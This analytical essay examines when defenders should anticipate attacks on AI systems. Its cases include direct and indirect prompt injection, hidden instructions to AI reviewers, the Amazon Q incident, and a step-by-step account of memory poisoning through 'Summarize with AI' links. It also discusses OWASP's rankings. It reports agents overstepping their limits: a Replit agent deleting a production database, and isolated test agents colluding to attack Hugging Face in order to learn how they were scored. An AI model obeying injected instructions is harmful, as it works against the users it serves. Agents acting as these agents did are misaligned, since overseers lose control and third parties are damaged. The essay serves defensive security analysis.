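Restricting who can change the stored conversations might take the manager's engineer a week, and he could start after the first news of a poisoning attack. Some defences can't be added that late. Suppose the company has trained its model on customer conversations for three years without recording where each one came from or who edited it. If the manager starts keeping records when news of a real attack arrives, she still can't reconstruct the missing ones. She may have to throw away the data and train the model again.

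Supporters of listing attacks before they are used make two arguments. The lead-time argument is that some defences take so long to build that a company must start before there are any victims. The arrival argument is that attackers will turn to AI systems once those systems are worth attacking. Someone could accept either argument and reject the other, because the first concerns the consequences of being late and the second concerns the chance of an attack.

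### When waiting costs something

Suppose a company needs L days to install a defence, and an attack reaches it D days after the attack's first publicly known use. If L is no greater than D, the company loses nothing by waiting for that first use before it starts. If L is greater, waiting leaves the company without the defence for L − D days.

If D is three months, a company that can install a filter in two weeks can safely wait, but one that needs nine months to rebuild an AI agent's permissions will be open to the attack for six months. D can also be close to zero. Attackers tried the 2026 flaw in Langflow, the tool for building agents, two days before its CVE record became public.

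So the lead-time argument gives the authors of a framework a reason to list early the attacks whose defences are slow to build, and much less reason to hurry with the rest. It also doesn't justify every early defence. If a defence costs c now and would prevent a loss of C later, it is worth buying when the chance p of an attack satisfies

p > c / C

In a hypothetical case, if records of its training data's sources cost a company $20,000, and not having them would cost it $400,000 after an attack, the records are worth having when the chance of an attack is above 5%. A real defence would prevent only part of the loss, which raises the threshold. But the threshold can still be low enough that a company should defend against an attack it doesn't expect to happen.

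### The precedent in cryptography

The best precedent for acting this early is replacing today's encryption before a quantum computer can break it. The White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) says that a powerful enough quantum computer will decrypt data protected by many common forms of cryptography and defeat existing ways of checking identity. Nobody has built such a machine. NIST officials quoted in The Quantum Insider's *NIST Cybersecurity Center Outlines Roadmap for Secure Migration* (2025) say that predictions vary widely, and that some people think it may be possible in less than ten years. They also point out that new algorithms have historically taken a long time to reach the systems that need them.

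Another reason not to wait is that spies can copy encrypted data today, store it, and decrypt it when they have a quantum computer. NIST calls this "harvest now, decrypt later" and concludes that data that must stay secret for decades needs protection before such a computer arrives. Dustin Moody, a NIST mathematician quoted in GovCIO Media's *NIST Releases First Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, gives the example of data that should stay secret for 15 years when a quantum computer is 10 years away, so anyone who copies the data now can read it for the last five of those years.

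The cryptographer Michele Mosca put this reasoning into a simple inequality. A company is already late if

x + y > z

where x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the move to new encryption takes, and z is the time until the machine exists. In Moody's example x is 15 and z is 10, so the company is late even if it could switch tomorrow. If the move takes five years, data sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 20, ten years after the machine arrives.

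Governments and companies have set deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption without waiting for an attack. Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* sets a target of 2029 and cites progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed to break current encryption. Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. He also reports that an executive order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but that seems too broad. According to postquantum.com's guide to *NIST IR 8547* (2024), NIST's draft plan for the transition, the 2030 date covers high-value and high-impact federal systems, and the others have until 2035.

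### Where AI differs

Some attacks on AI have this delayed effect. A web page poisoned today could enter the training data of a model built next year. A company can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them, so anyone who keeps a copy can use methods invented later to try to extract the training data. The comparison with encryption is close for these attacks, and a warning after the first victim could come years too late.

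Most attacks on AI aren't like this. An attacker who learns next year how to inject instructions into an email assistant gains nothing from emails the assistant processed this year, unless he can still reach them. In some cases the company can also respond quickly, for example by taking away the assistant's permission to send messages.

The quantum threat is also better understood. In 1994, Peter Shor published the algorithm that would break the most widely used public-key encryption, so the main uncertainty is when engineers will build a machine that can run it at the necessary scale. Few people doubt that intelligence agencies would use one. Researchers already have a working method for membership inference, but it is uncertain whether any attacker wants the result.

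A third difference is that organisations can move to quantum-resistant cryptography, for which NIST has published three final standards. Prompt injection has no equivalent remedy, so companies wouldn't know how to comply with a law that required them to eliminate it by 2030. A law could still require limits on what an assistant may do after an injection.

Even the replacement encryption is less certain than its designers hoped. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on two of the new standards. The attack only slightly weakens the mathematics behind them and poses no practical risk today. The National Security Agency still wants organisations to move faster, but according to Otto, it also advises making encryption easy to replace.

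A company that prepares for an AI attack nobody has used will probably get some details wrong. A record of where data came from would still help against many kinds of poisoning, including kinds nobody has tried, but a detector trained to recognise one published backdoor might be useless by the time attackers actually use one. The lead-time argument is therefore much stronger for starting early on general defences than for buying specialised ones early.

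### Finding risks in a design

The software security specialist Gary McGraw and his colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group in Virginia, argue that engineers should look for risks in a system's design, whether or not anyone knows of an attack. In January 2020 they divided a generic machine learning system into nine components, such as the raw data, the inputs and the model, and identified 78 risks by asking what could go wrong in each.

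A system's design shows which kinds of failure are possible, including any that a list of attacks omits because nobody has thought of them yet. For example, an engineer who knows that a language model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's email in the same stream of text can work out that the stranger might give it orders, an attack known as prompt injection. Programmers already knew the general problem from SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant only for data. The usual remedy for SQL injection is to send commands and data separately, and the engineer would notice that a language model offers no reliable way to do that.

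The argument is a convincing reason to study designs, and the asset-based method from Intel's researchers takes a similar approach. It is less convincing as a way to decide what to fix first. McGraw and his colleagues put adversarial examples first in the top ten they chose from their 78 risks, but real attackers have since shown little interest in optimised adversarial examples. Studying the design helped identify what could fail, but it was a poor guide to what attackers would want, so defenders also need some account of how attackers choose.

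### Why attackers would come

The arrival argument supplies one. It has three premises:

1. Attackers take the cheapest route to a gain.
2. As companies deploy AI systems and connect them to valuable things, the gain from attacking the AI part rises.
3. Other routes to the same gain do not stay cheaper.

If all three are true, attackers will eventually target the AI part of a system, and a list that includes such attacks early is a forecast of later records.

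There is good evidence for the first premise, that attackers take the easiest route. Phishers who faced a deep-learning detector blurred and stretched logos, and people who mined cryptocurrency on other companies' Ray servers used a missing permission check. Attackers weigh the risk of being caught and the effort of learning something new as well as the money involved, so they may keep an old tool after a better one appears. There are exceptions, such as pranksters who enjoy the difficulty and states that will accept more difficulty for secrecy. But if the premise is right, most of the clever methods in the research literature will never be worth attackers' while, which is awkward for people who want long lists of attacks.

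The second premise depends on what the system is allowed to do. An attacker who controls a chat assistant that only answers questions about opening hours can do little more than embarrass its owner. Once the company connects the assistant to its email and customer records, the attacker can obtain what previously required an employee's login. Deployment doesn't increase the gain from every attack. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish could help a saboteur or an extortionist, but it would be useless to an ordinary thief however popular the product was.

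The third premise is the weakest. Ordinary flaws remain plentiful, and AI is making them cheaper to exploit. If an AI agent can exploit a published flaw for about $1.50, as the *FORGE* experiments suggest, an attacker has less reason to spend a week attacking a model. Raff and colleagues warn that attacks on models will become the easiest way in, but this applies only if companies improve their ordinary security. The same AI tools could help them do that, though nobody knows yet whether the tools will help defenders more than attackers.

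The argument needs only a narrower third premise, though, which is that for at least some gains, no other route is easier than attacking the AI. Some gains are hard or impossible to get by conventional means. Someone who wants an assistant to recommend his product to strangers, for example, can't easily achieve that by stealing the company's passwords. Attackers with such goals may target the AI component even while conventional flaws are still widespread. The narrower premise is easier to defend and more useful, because it implies that defenders should expect attacks on AI first where attackers want something that only the AI can give them.

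### Prompt injection from 2022 to 2026

Prompt injection is the best test of the argument, because people wrote about it before attackers had much to gain from it. In September 2022 the programmer Simon Willison named it by analogy with SQL injection, after Riley Goodside posted examples that made OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore its instructions. Within days, Twitter users were doing the same to a bot that promoted remote work, and got it to claim responsibility for the 1986 Challenger disaster.

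That was a real attack on a system whose owner had not agreed to a test, though the attackers gained only amusement. There was little else to gain from a language model connected only to a Twitter account. The attack also took almost no effort, since they could type it in ordinary English.

In February 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues extended prompt injection to indirect injection, in which the attacker's instructions are in web pages or other material that a model retrieves. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Over the next two years, researchers demonstrated versions of the attack on many other commercial products, including Copilot, where the attack was called EchoLeak.

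Well-documented cases of people using the attack for their own advantage came later. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as to give only positive reviews. Adding the instructions in white or tiny text took very little effort, and they were meant to win a favourable review from any referee who had handed the work to a language model. In the same month an intruder added a prompt to Amazon's coding assistant, Q, instructing it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected.

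The papers came from academics seeking an advantage, and no one showed how many reviews they had changed. The Amazon intruder got his text into the product by altering its code, so the attack began conventionally and used the model only for the damage. Still, both cases show people trying to direct other people's AI systems for their own ends, about 29 months after the Greshake paper.

The gap between direct and indirect injection fits the second premise fairly well. Pranksters used direct injection at once because public bots already existed. Indirect injection was of little use until many people let AI systems read strangers' material and relied on the results. For example, it wasn't worth hiding a message to a chatbot in a paper until referees started using chatbots.

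### Poisoned memories

The clearest evidence from 2026 concerns assistants that remember things between conversations. An assistant might store its user's preference for short answers and apply it months later. An outsider who can add an entry to that memory can influence future answers without attacking again.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The attack works as follows:

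1. A company puts the button next to an article. The link behind it opens the reader's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in.
2. The prompt asks for a summary, which is what the reader expects. It also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.
3. The reader clicks, and the assistant may save the instruction as if it were the reader's own preference.
4. Weeks later, the reader asks for a recommendation, and the assistant favours that company.

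Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Several promoted health or financial sites, where a biased answer could do real harm. One came from a security company, and some contained passages of advertising copy for the assistant to remember.

The researchers traced the trend to free tools that generate such buttons. The makers of these tools advertise them as a way to promote a website to language models. A marketer can install one as a website plugin without knowing any machine learning. The alternatives are to pay for advertisements or work on search rankings, and neither would make an assistant recommend the company as if by its own judgment. The case therefore satisfies all three premises, including the revised third one.

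There is much less evidence of harm. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. It doesn't report how many readers clicked or how many recommendations changed. It illustrates the damage with invented examples, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory. Microsoft also has a commercial interest because it sells security products, although it published search queries that let its customers look for the links themselves.

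Every case involved a real business. Microsoft describes these companies as "Legitimate businesses, not threat actors", and MITRE's top grade, Realized, requires a threat actor. This may be why ATLAS still graded memory poisoning as Demonstrated in July 2026, five months after Microsoft's report, in which case the grade was not simply out of date. But a marketer who secretly plants an instruction in a stranger's assistant is attacking it in any ordinary sense of the word, even if he runs a respectable company. The cases are fairly mild examples of observed exploitation, and the same method would work for a fraudster.

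This also suggests that defenders may be watching the wrong groups for the first attacks. Marketers and academics were among the early users of hidden instructions, and neither group appears in the usual catalogues of criminal gangs and state hackers. Defenders who waited for a known gang to adopt memory poisoning would have missed 31 companies that had already tried it.

### OWASP's list for agents

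OWASP (2025) had already listed memory poisoning when Microsoft reported these cases. Memory and context poisoning is the sixth entry in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a separate list for AI systems that plan and act, published on 9 December 2025.

The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), write in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "These are not theoretical risks" and call them the lived experience of the first people to adopt agents. They name an example for six of the ten entries. At least four were demonstrations by researchers, including EchoLeak and an attack on Google's Gemini that planted false memories. These would be Demonstrated on MITRE's scale, which is well above theoretical, but they weren't the experiences of victims. The other two were the Amazon Q case and an accident on the coding platform Replit, where an agent deleted a production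 database.

The remaining four entries have no named case in the announcement. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) offers scenarios for three of them. In one, an attacker registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description, and other agents send it their messages. In another, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents shut down the network in response. In the third, a finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant says it has checked the rules. All three are plausible, and a framework that follows anticipatory inclusion should contain some entries like them. Labeling them as forecasts would be more accurate than presenting all ten entries as experience.

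Events have tested the last entry, rogue agents, most severely. A release-candidate version in Sotiropoulos's slides describes compromised or malicious agents that depart from their intended goals, collude, copy themselves or take over workflows, and so act as insider threats. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry covers an agent's behavior after it has gone astray, whatever the cause. The supporting case, Replit, involved one agent and no collusion, so the inclusion of collusion went beyond the evidence given for the entry.

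METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation communicated with each other during a test, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the test was scored. The entry had already described agents that abandon their assigned task and collude, but the rest of its wording fits this case less well because no outsider had taken control of the agents and the victim was a different company from the one that ran them.

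One success doesn't establish that OWASP's experts can forecast well, especially since the entry is broad and broad entries are more likely to come true. An entry that said only "agents will misbehave" would also have come true, but it wouldn't have helped anyone prepare. The mention of collusion is more impressive because it was specific, and a defender who took it seriously would have checked whether supposedly separate agents could reach each other.

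### Attacks that have hardly appeared

For every anticipated attack that has since been used, a sceptic can name one that researchers still expect after years, such as optimised adversarial examples or membership inference. If the argument that anticipated attacks are eventually used implied that all of these attacks were equally likely, it would have a poor record.

It doesn't, because the premises are not equally true of each attack:

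| Attack | What the attacker gains | Cheaper route to the same gain | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Control over what a bot says or does | Often none | Within days of getting its name |
| Memory poisoning | Lasting favour in an assistant's recommendations | Probably none | Attempts by 31 companies in 60 days |
| Optimised adversarial examples | A wrong answer from a classifier | Simple changes, such as a blurred logo | No documented harm |
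| Membership inference | Knowledge that a record was in the training data | Often, stealing the records themselves | None known |

Optimised adversarial examples fail the third premise. Criminals want to get past classifiers, and had more to gain from it as companies deployed more of them, but cruder tricks worked too. That could change if a company trained its detector to resist every crude trick, or if somebody sold a tool that made optimised examples just as easy to produce. The free tools for memory poisoning show how quickly a method can spread once people can use it without understanding it.

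Membership inference mostly fails the second, because the attacker can rarely sell what he learns. An investigator or a blackmailer might value the information if the data came from a clinic for a stigmatised illness, but he would learn more by breaking into the clinic's database. This explanation is less certain for membership inference because the attack is hard to notice.

The same reasoning applies to the 250-document backdoor. An attacker who could reliably plant one in a popular coding model might gain a great deal if the trigger made the model write insecure code. But the attacker would have to get the documents through the developer's filters, wait months for training to finish, and hope that later training didn't remove the behaviour. This would take longer than stealing a programmer's password. On present evidence, there is some reason to expect such an attack from a patient state,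 but little reason to expect one from an ordinary criminal.

Explanations like these are easy to construct after the event. If criminals had taken up adversarial examples in 2018, a supporter of the argument could have said that classifiers had become valuable targets and crude tricks no longer worked. The table shows that the premises are consistent with what happened, but only a prediction made in advance could show that they explain it.

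### A prediction that can fail

The most serious objection to the arrival argument is that its prediction, "attackers will come," has no date. A supporter can always explain the absence of attacks by saying it is too early, and can count any attack that does occur as confirmation. Critics therefore can never show that the prediction is wrong, and a salesman can repeat it every year.

A supporter can meet the objection by stating the conditions and a time limit before he looks at the result. He might say that an attack will come if three conditions hold:

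- It works on a product that strangers can reach, with the product's usual defences in place.
- An ordinary programmer can carry it out in a day, or somebody has published a tool that does it.
- It gives the attacker something that he can't get more cheaply in another way.

He then predicts that within three years of all three becoming true, at least three unrelated attackers will have used the attack on targets that had not agreed to a test. If they haven't, he was wrong about that attack.

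The numbers are a matter of judgement, but the supporter must fix them in advance. Three years is slightly longer than indirect prompt injection took, and because that case helped to set the limit, it can't count as a success for the prediction. Someone other than the supporter should decide whether the conditions hold and record the date. Without these safeguards, he could excuse any failure by finding an easier route that he had overlooked.

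The restated claim can be proved wrong. A supporter who judged in 2013 that optimised adversarial examples met the conditions would have been proved wrong in 2016, when the three years ended. If he had judged that they didn't meet the conditions, because attackers had easier tricks, he would have had no grounds for calling the attack imminent. For the 250-document backdoor, the three years have not begun, since nobody has shown that it meets the first condition. A good current test would be the attack that hides instructions in the results a tool returns to an agent, which ATLAS graded only Feasible in July 2026. If someone shows this year that the attack meets the conditions, the deadline will fall in 2029.

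A forecaster could also give each attack on a list a probability, which would let critics judge the list as a whole. Suppose he gives ten attacks a 70% chance each of appearing within three years, and only two appear. If the attacks were independent and his probabilities were correct, two or fewer would appear in only about one list in 630. Real attacks aren't independent, since one cheap tool or one change in the market can affect several of them, so critics should be less sure that his probabilities were wrong. They would still have good reason to distrust his next list.

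A forecast of an attack that leaves no trace must also specify where evidence should turn up. Public reports are a reasonable place to look for memory poisoning, because the links remain in people's email, but a bad place to look for backdoors. To check a forecast about backdoors, the forecaster could ask inspectors to test a fixed number of models. If 1% of models in use contained a backdoor and the inspectors could find 80% of those, a random sample of 300 models would give them about a 91% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would then count against the forecast, whereas an empty incident database would mean very little.

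If he lost such a bet, he would not have to give up every early defence. The manager's records of where her training data came from were worth spending $20,000 on if the chance of attack was above 5%, and a forecaster who had said 70% and been wrong might still reasonably put the chance at 10%.

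## When expert votes and incident data disagreed: the 2026 OWASP list

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications began as a set of forecasts, and the project had no large body of incident records to check them against until 2026. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, drafted the first list in 2023 from research papers and blog posts. He later told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical at that stage. That slightly overstates the case, because Twitter users had hijacked a bot with prompt injection in September 2022, but he had no incident record to count.

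Prompt injection has ranked first in all three editions. The second edition, published in November 2024 and dated 2025, dropped an entry on insecure plugins and folded model theft into a broader entry on unlimited use of resources. It added entries on leaked system prompts and on weaknesses in embeddings, the strings of numbers that let software search documents by meaning. These changes were based on expert judgement.

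The third edition came out in early August 2026. On 12 August, the project's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest, according to *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Taiwanese blog post. A team that checked only that page would have planned its work around the old ranking.

### How OWASP combined the vote with the records

For the new edition, OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project then built classifiers, programs that assign each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to be sorted. Wilson told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years the project had enough data to affect the ranking.

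Practitioners voted, as they had for earlier editions. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells security testing, reports that the vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incident data for one-quarter. It says this is because one year of incident data should not override the judgment of hundreds of people who attack and defend these systems every day. This is a fair reason to be cautious with a new source of data, but it would justify a weight of 60% or 90% for the vote about as well as 75%.

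| Entry | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal data, trade secrets or passwords | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | Models with more tools, permissions or independence than they need | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | Tampered or untrustworthy models, datasets and software packages | 3 | 4 |
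| Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training data or model parameters | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests that run up costs, overload a service or copy its model | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | False output that a person or a program acts on | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Leaks of instructions and other material that users are not meant to see | 7 | 8 |
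| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in how an application stores and searches documents for a model | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Software that uses a model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. Invicti says excessive agency rose the most, but it rose only three. Improper output handling fell the most, by five places, even though OWASP broadened the entry. OWASP also broadened prompt injection to include instructions hidden in images and sound and instructions that persist in a model's memory, so the 2025 and 2026 ranks are not exactly comparable.

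Accounts differ on where the vote and the data agreed most. Invicti says they fully agreed only on sensitive information disclosure. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, which backs the project, says they agreed most clearly on excessive agency. Both may be right if sensitive information disclosure had the same rank in the vote and the data, while excessive agency rose in both.

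### The two largest gaps

If OWASP had ranked the entries by incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Practitioners put misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data.

If prompt injection ranked 11th or lower by incidents, at least ten other categories ranked above it. The published Top 10 includes only nine categories besides prompt injection, so at least one category with a stronger incident record was left out.

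OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to what it calls the defence effect. It argues that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. On this account, the public count understates the danger because defenders block attacks that would otherwise be counted.

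For misinformation, OWASP's explanation is that people now let models do more. A false answer from a model that could only chat misled whoever read it, but when a model's output triggers other software, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action", in OWASP's words. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent report about a serious flaw that doesn't exist, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. It suggests that the voters were still thinking of the older, less connected systems.

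OWASP therefore follows the practitioners' votes on prompt injection but the incident data on misinformation. Both choices could be right, but reporting bias would be a simpler explanation for both gaps. Chatbot errors are easy to notice and make good news stories. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. But a hidden instruction that makes an assistant leak a document may leave the victim with nothing to report. Databases built from public reports would then contain too much misinformation and too little prompt injection, regardless of what defenders did.

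The voters may also have ranked false answers low because security practitioners tend to think about what an attacker will do, and a model's wrong answer usually involves no attacker. They could have ranked them low even if they knew false answers were common.

### Why prompt injection stayed first

The published weights don't by themselves explain the result. Suppose that prompt injection was first in the vote and 12th by incidents, and that sensitive information disclosure was second in both. If OWASP had simply averaged the ranks, the results would have been:

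prompt injection: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.00

The lower average ranks higher, so prompt injection would have lost first place. This result barely depends on the assumption that it ranked 12th in the incident data. At 11th, the best rank outside the top ten, prompt injection would still have averaged 3.5. The runner-up in the vote would have finished behind that only with an incident rank of ninth or worse, and the third-place entry in the vote only with a rank of sixth or worse. Ranks that low are hard to reconcile with reports that the vote and the data agreed closely on the entries that finished second and third.

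OWASP must therefore have done something other than average the ranks. One possibility is that it averaged scores, which preserve the size of a lead where ranks discard it. Say that prompt injection got 90 points out of 100 in the vote and 5 for incidents, and that sensitive information disclosure got 70 and 60. These numbers are invented, but with the published weights they give:

prompt injection: 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 5 = 68.75

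sensitive information disclosure: 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 60 = 67.5

Prompt injection narrowly stays ahead. The vote has three times the weight of the incident data, so a 20-point lead in the vote outweighs any deficit of less than 60 points in the incident data.

Another formula would also work. If OWASP had raised the vote rank to the power 0.75 and the incident rank to the power 0.25, then multiplied the results, prompt injection would have scored about 1.86 and sensitive information disclosure exactly 2. A single very bad rank raises the score much less when the ranks are multiplied this way than when they are added.

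The last possibility is that the project's leaders saw the combined result and put prompt injection at the top anyway. Invicti, which quotes the document at length, gives the weights but no formula, and calls the defence effect the main reason prompt injection kept its place. That wording fits an editorial decision, but it could also loosely describe a calculation that the vote had already settled.

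If OWASP averaged scores, prompt injection came first because practitioners voted for it by a wide margin, and the defence effect is commentary that didn't affect the ranking. If the leaders overrode the calculation, its first place depends on the defence effect being real. Averaging is more likely because it needs no exception to the stated weights, but only the formula and the underlying numbers could confirm it.

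### What the records count

OWASP calls the 7,714 records incidents, but not all of them describe harmful events. An entry in a vulnerability database normally describes a flaw in a product. EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, would count as one record although Microsoft knew of no affected customer. The missing permission check in Ray would also count as one, although attackers used it against possibly hundreds of organisations. The number of records measures how many separate flaws people have found and published, and is a poor measure of how often attackers use each one.

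The database of AI harms is closer to a list of real events, but it includes accidents. For example, no attacker was involved when the Replit agent deleted a production database. Unreliable output also made up over a quarter of Huwyler's smaller collection, which helps to explain why misinformation ranked so high in OWASP's data.

The incident-based quarter of the OWASP ranking therefore includes accidents and flaws that nobody has used, as well as observed exploitation. Ranking threats by what attackers do would require removing those accidents and unused flaws. That would probably move misinformation down a good deal, and it might move prompt injection up or down, depending on how many of its records are researchers' demonstrations.

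A simple count also doesn't measure harm. A hundred wrong answers about refunds, at a few hundred dollars each, may cost less than one leak of 40,000 customer records.

The sorting also adds some error. If the classifiers misread one record in ten, they made about 660 mistakes, which could move a small category several places. The 1,075 records without enough detail may not be a random sample. Leak reports often describe what got out without explaining how, and an injection would be hardest to recognise in those reports.

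### Rival explanations for the low count

The defence effect combines the claims that attackers often try prompt injection and that defenders stop most attempts before they do any harm. Microsoft's discovery of memory-planting prompts in email traffic gives some support to the first claim, because few of those prompts would have become separate entries in a public database. But Microsoft did not report that anyone's defences had stopped them, so the case does not support OWASP's second claim.

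The second claim seems inconsistent with what OWASP's own people say about the defences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026. In the 2026 list, OWASP advises companies to assume that attackers will fool the model and to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks".

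The two positions are compatible if defenders mostly succeed by limiting the damage. Least privilege leaves an attacker little to take, and companies don't report attacks that achieved nothing. If so, companies without such limits should be suffering visible harm. BCG's small survey suggests there are many of them, though good ordinary access control may protect some. But OWASP credits "mature teams" with holding the attacks off, so the defence effect does not explain why less mature teams have produced so few public cases.

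Sensitive information disclosure is also an awkward comparison for OWASP. Companies work hard to prevent leaks too, and have done so for much longer, yet leaks rank high in the incident data. Defenders' effort therefore doesn't always lower a threat's rank there. One difference is that many countries require companies to report leaks of personal data, whereas few companies have to report prompt injections.

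#### Causes filed under their consequences

A second explanation is that prompt injection is common in the records but classified under other names. Infosecurity Magazine describes prompt injection as a route to several kinds of harm, including the disclosure of sensitive information, which has its own entry on the list. EchoLeak fits at least three entries. It began with an injection, sent data out through an image address, and exposed private data. OWASP now covers the second step under improper output handling. A classifier that had to choose one category could reasonably have chosen any of the three.

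OWASP seems to be aware of the overlap. Eric describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges the ten entries in three rings. The outer ring holds the ways into a system, the middle ring holds weaknesses that make an attack worse, and the centre holds the final harms. Excessive agency and improper output handling are in the middle ring, both with dashed outlines because they can play more than one role. The rings are a sensible way to explain an attack, but they also show that the list ranks causes against their own consequences.

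Classifying the same incidents by cause or by consequence can produce very different counts. Suppose 100 incidents all begin with prompt injection. Sixty end in a leak, 25 in an action that the assistant should not have taken, and 15 in nothing worse than a strange reply. If the classifiers go by cause, they record all 100 as prompt injection. If they go by consequence, they record 60 as sensitive information disclosure, 25 as excessive agency, and only 15 as prompt injection.

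OWASP could check this with fairly little work. Two people could read 300 of the records filed under leaks and excessive agency and count how many began with an injection. If 40% did, that would explain most of the discrepancy. Outsiders could try something similar with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index that maps more than 7,000 incidents to the OWASP categories and charts the most common attack methods. It is about the same size as OWASP's collection but isn't necessarily the same one.

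#### Events that never reach a database

Vulnerability databases, like CISA's catalogue, may never list a successful injection, and databases of harms leave out any attack the victim doesn't notice.

This explanation is hard to separate from the defence effect using the databases alone, since both predict a low count. If OWASP is right, security teams' spending is working, but if the databases miss the attacks, the count doesn't show whether it is. Invicti says low counts "mean the defenses are working", which is more than the data can support.

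#### A smaller risk than the experts believe

The practitioners may be wrong, which is the explanation OWASP has most reason to dislike. They have seen many impressive demonstrations, and someone who has watched an assistant hand over private files is unlikely to forget it. Attackers may still find it easier to use stolen passwords and exploit unpatched servers. The best-documented uses of injection for gain so far were by academics and marketers, and were fairly mild.

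The arrival argument still gives good reasons to expect more prompt injection, but weaker reasons to believe it already causes more harm than anything else on the list, which is how many readers will interpret its first-place ranking.

Filing incidents by consequence probably explains a good part of the gap between the votes and the incident data, because the entries' definitions clearly overlap. Missing reports almost certainly explain some of it too. The defence effect may be real, but so far it has the least direct evidence of the four explanations.

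### How much a low count should change anyone's mind

A short calculation shows when a low count ought to matter. Suppose a practitioner is 80% confident that prompt injection is a high risk, meaning that attackers would do serious harm with it to many unprotected products. She then learns that the incident count is low. If the risk were in fact low, she would expect a low count 90% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new level of confidence:

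P(high | low count) = 0.8a / (0.8a + 0.2 × 0.9)

Here a is the probability of a low count if the risk is high. All the numbers are illustrative, and the result depends almost entirely on a:

| Chance of a low count if the risk is high (a) | Her confidence afterwards that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| 90% | 80% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 31% |

In the first row, defenders stop nearly everything or the databases record almost nothing, so she would see a low count whether the risk is high or low, and she learns nothing from it. In the last row, the databases would normally have picked up a serious threat, so its absence should change her mind. A low count lowers her confidence that the risk is high exactly when that count is more likely if the risk is low than if it is high.

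She may not know which row applies. If she thinks a is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the low count had a 50% chance of occurring under a high risk, and her confidence should fall to 69%. So a practitioner who finds the defence effect plausible but unproven should become somewhat less sure about prompt injection.

The calculation also shows that prompt injection can rank high without the defence effect, because missing reports and filing incidents by consequence raise *a* just as well. The low count would be positive evidence of danger only if defenders suppressed a serious threat so thoroughly that it left fewer records than a trivial one. That can happen, but OWASP would need to show that it did.

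### What would refute the defence effect

Explanations of this kind can fit any incident count. If the databases contained many prompt injections, practitioners would say the threat was serious. They contain few, which OWASP explains by saying that defenders are fighting the threat hard. Someone who accepts both explanations can't use the count to judge how serious the threat is.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) that although a successful break-in proves a system was insecure, no observation can prove that a system is secure, because an attack might come tomorrow. Nobody can therefore refute a claim that some measure is necessary for security, since that would require showing that a system without the measure was secure. If a company stops making its staff change their passwords every 90 days and suffers no break-in, a supporter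 of the rule can always say that the company has been lucky.

Herley concluded from this that security measures pile up, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can justify removing one. He also concluded that experts lack a systematic way to decide which measures matter most, so they end up comparing their assumptions. OWASP's limit of ten entries partly prevents the first problem, since every addition removes another entry, but the second problem applies quite well to a vote.

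The defence effect is still falsifiable, because his argument concerns claims about what security requires, whereas the defence effect is a claim about why a number is low. If defenders are stopping many attacks, attackers should succeed more often where the defences are missing.

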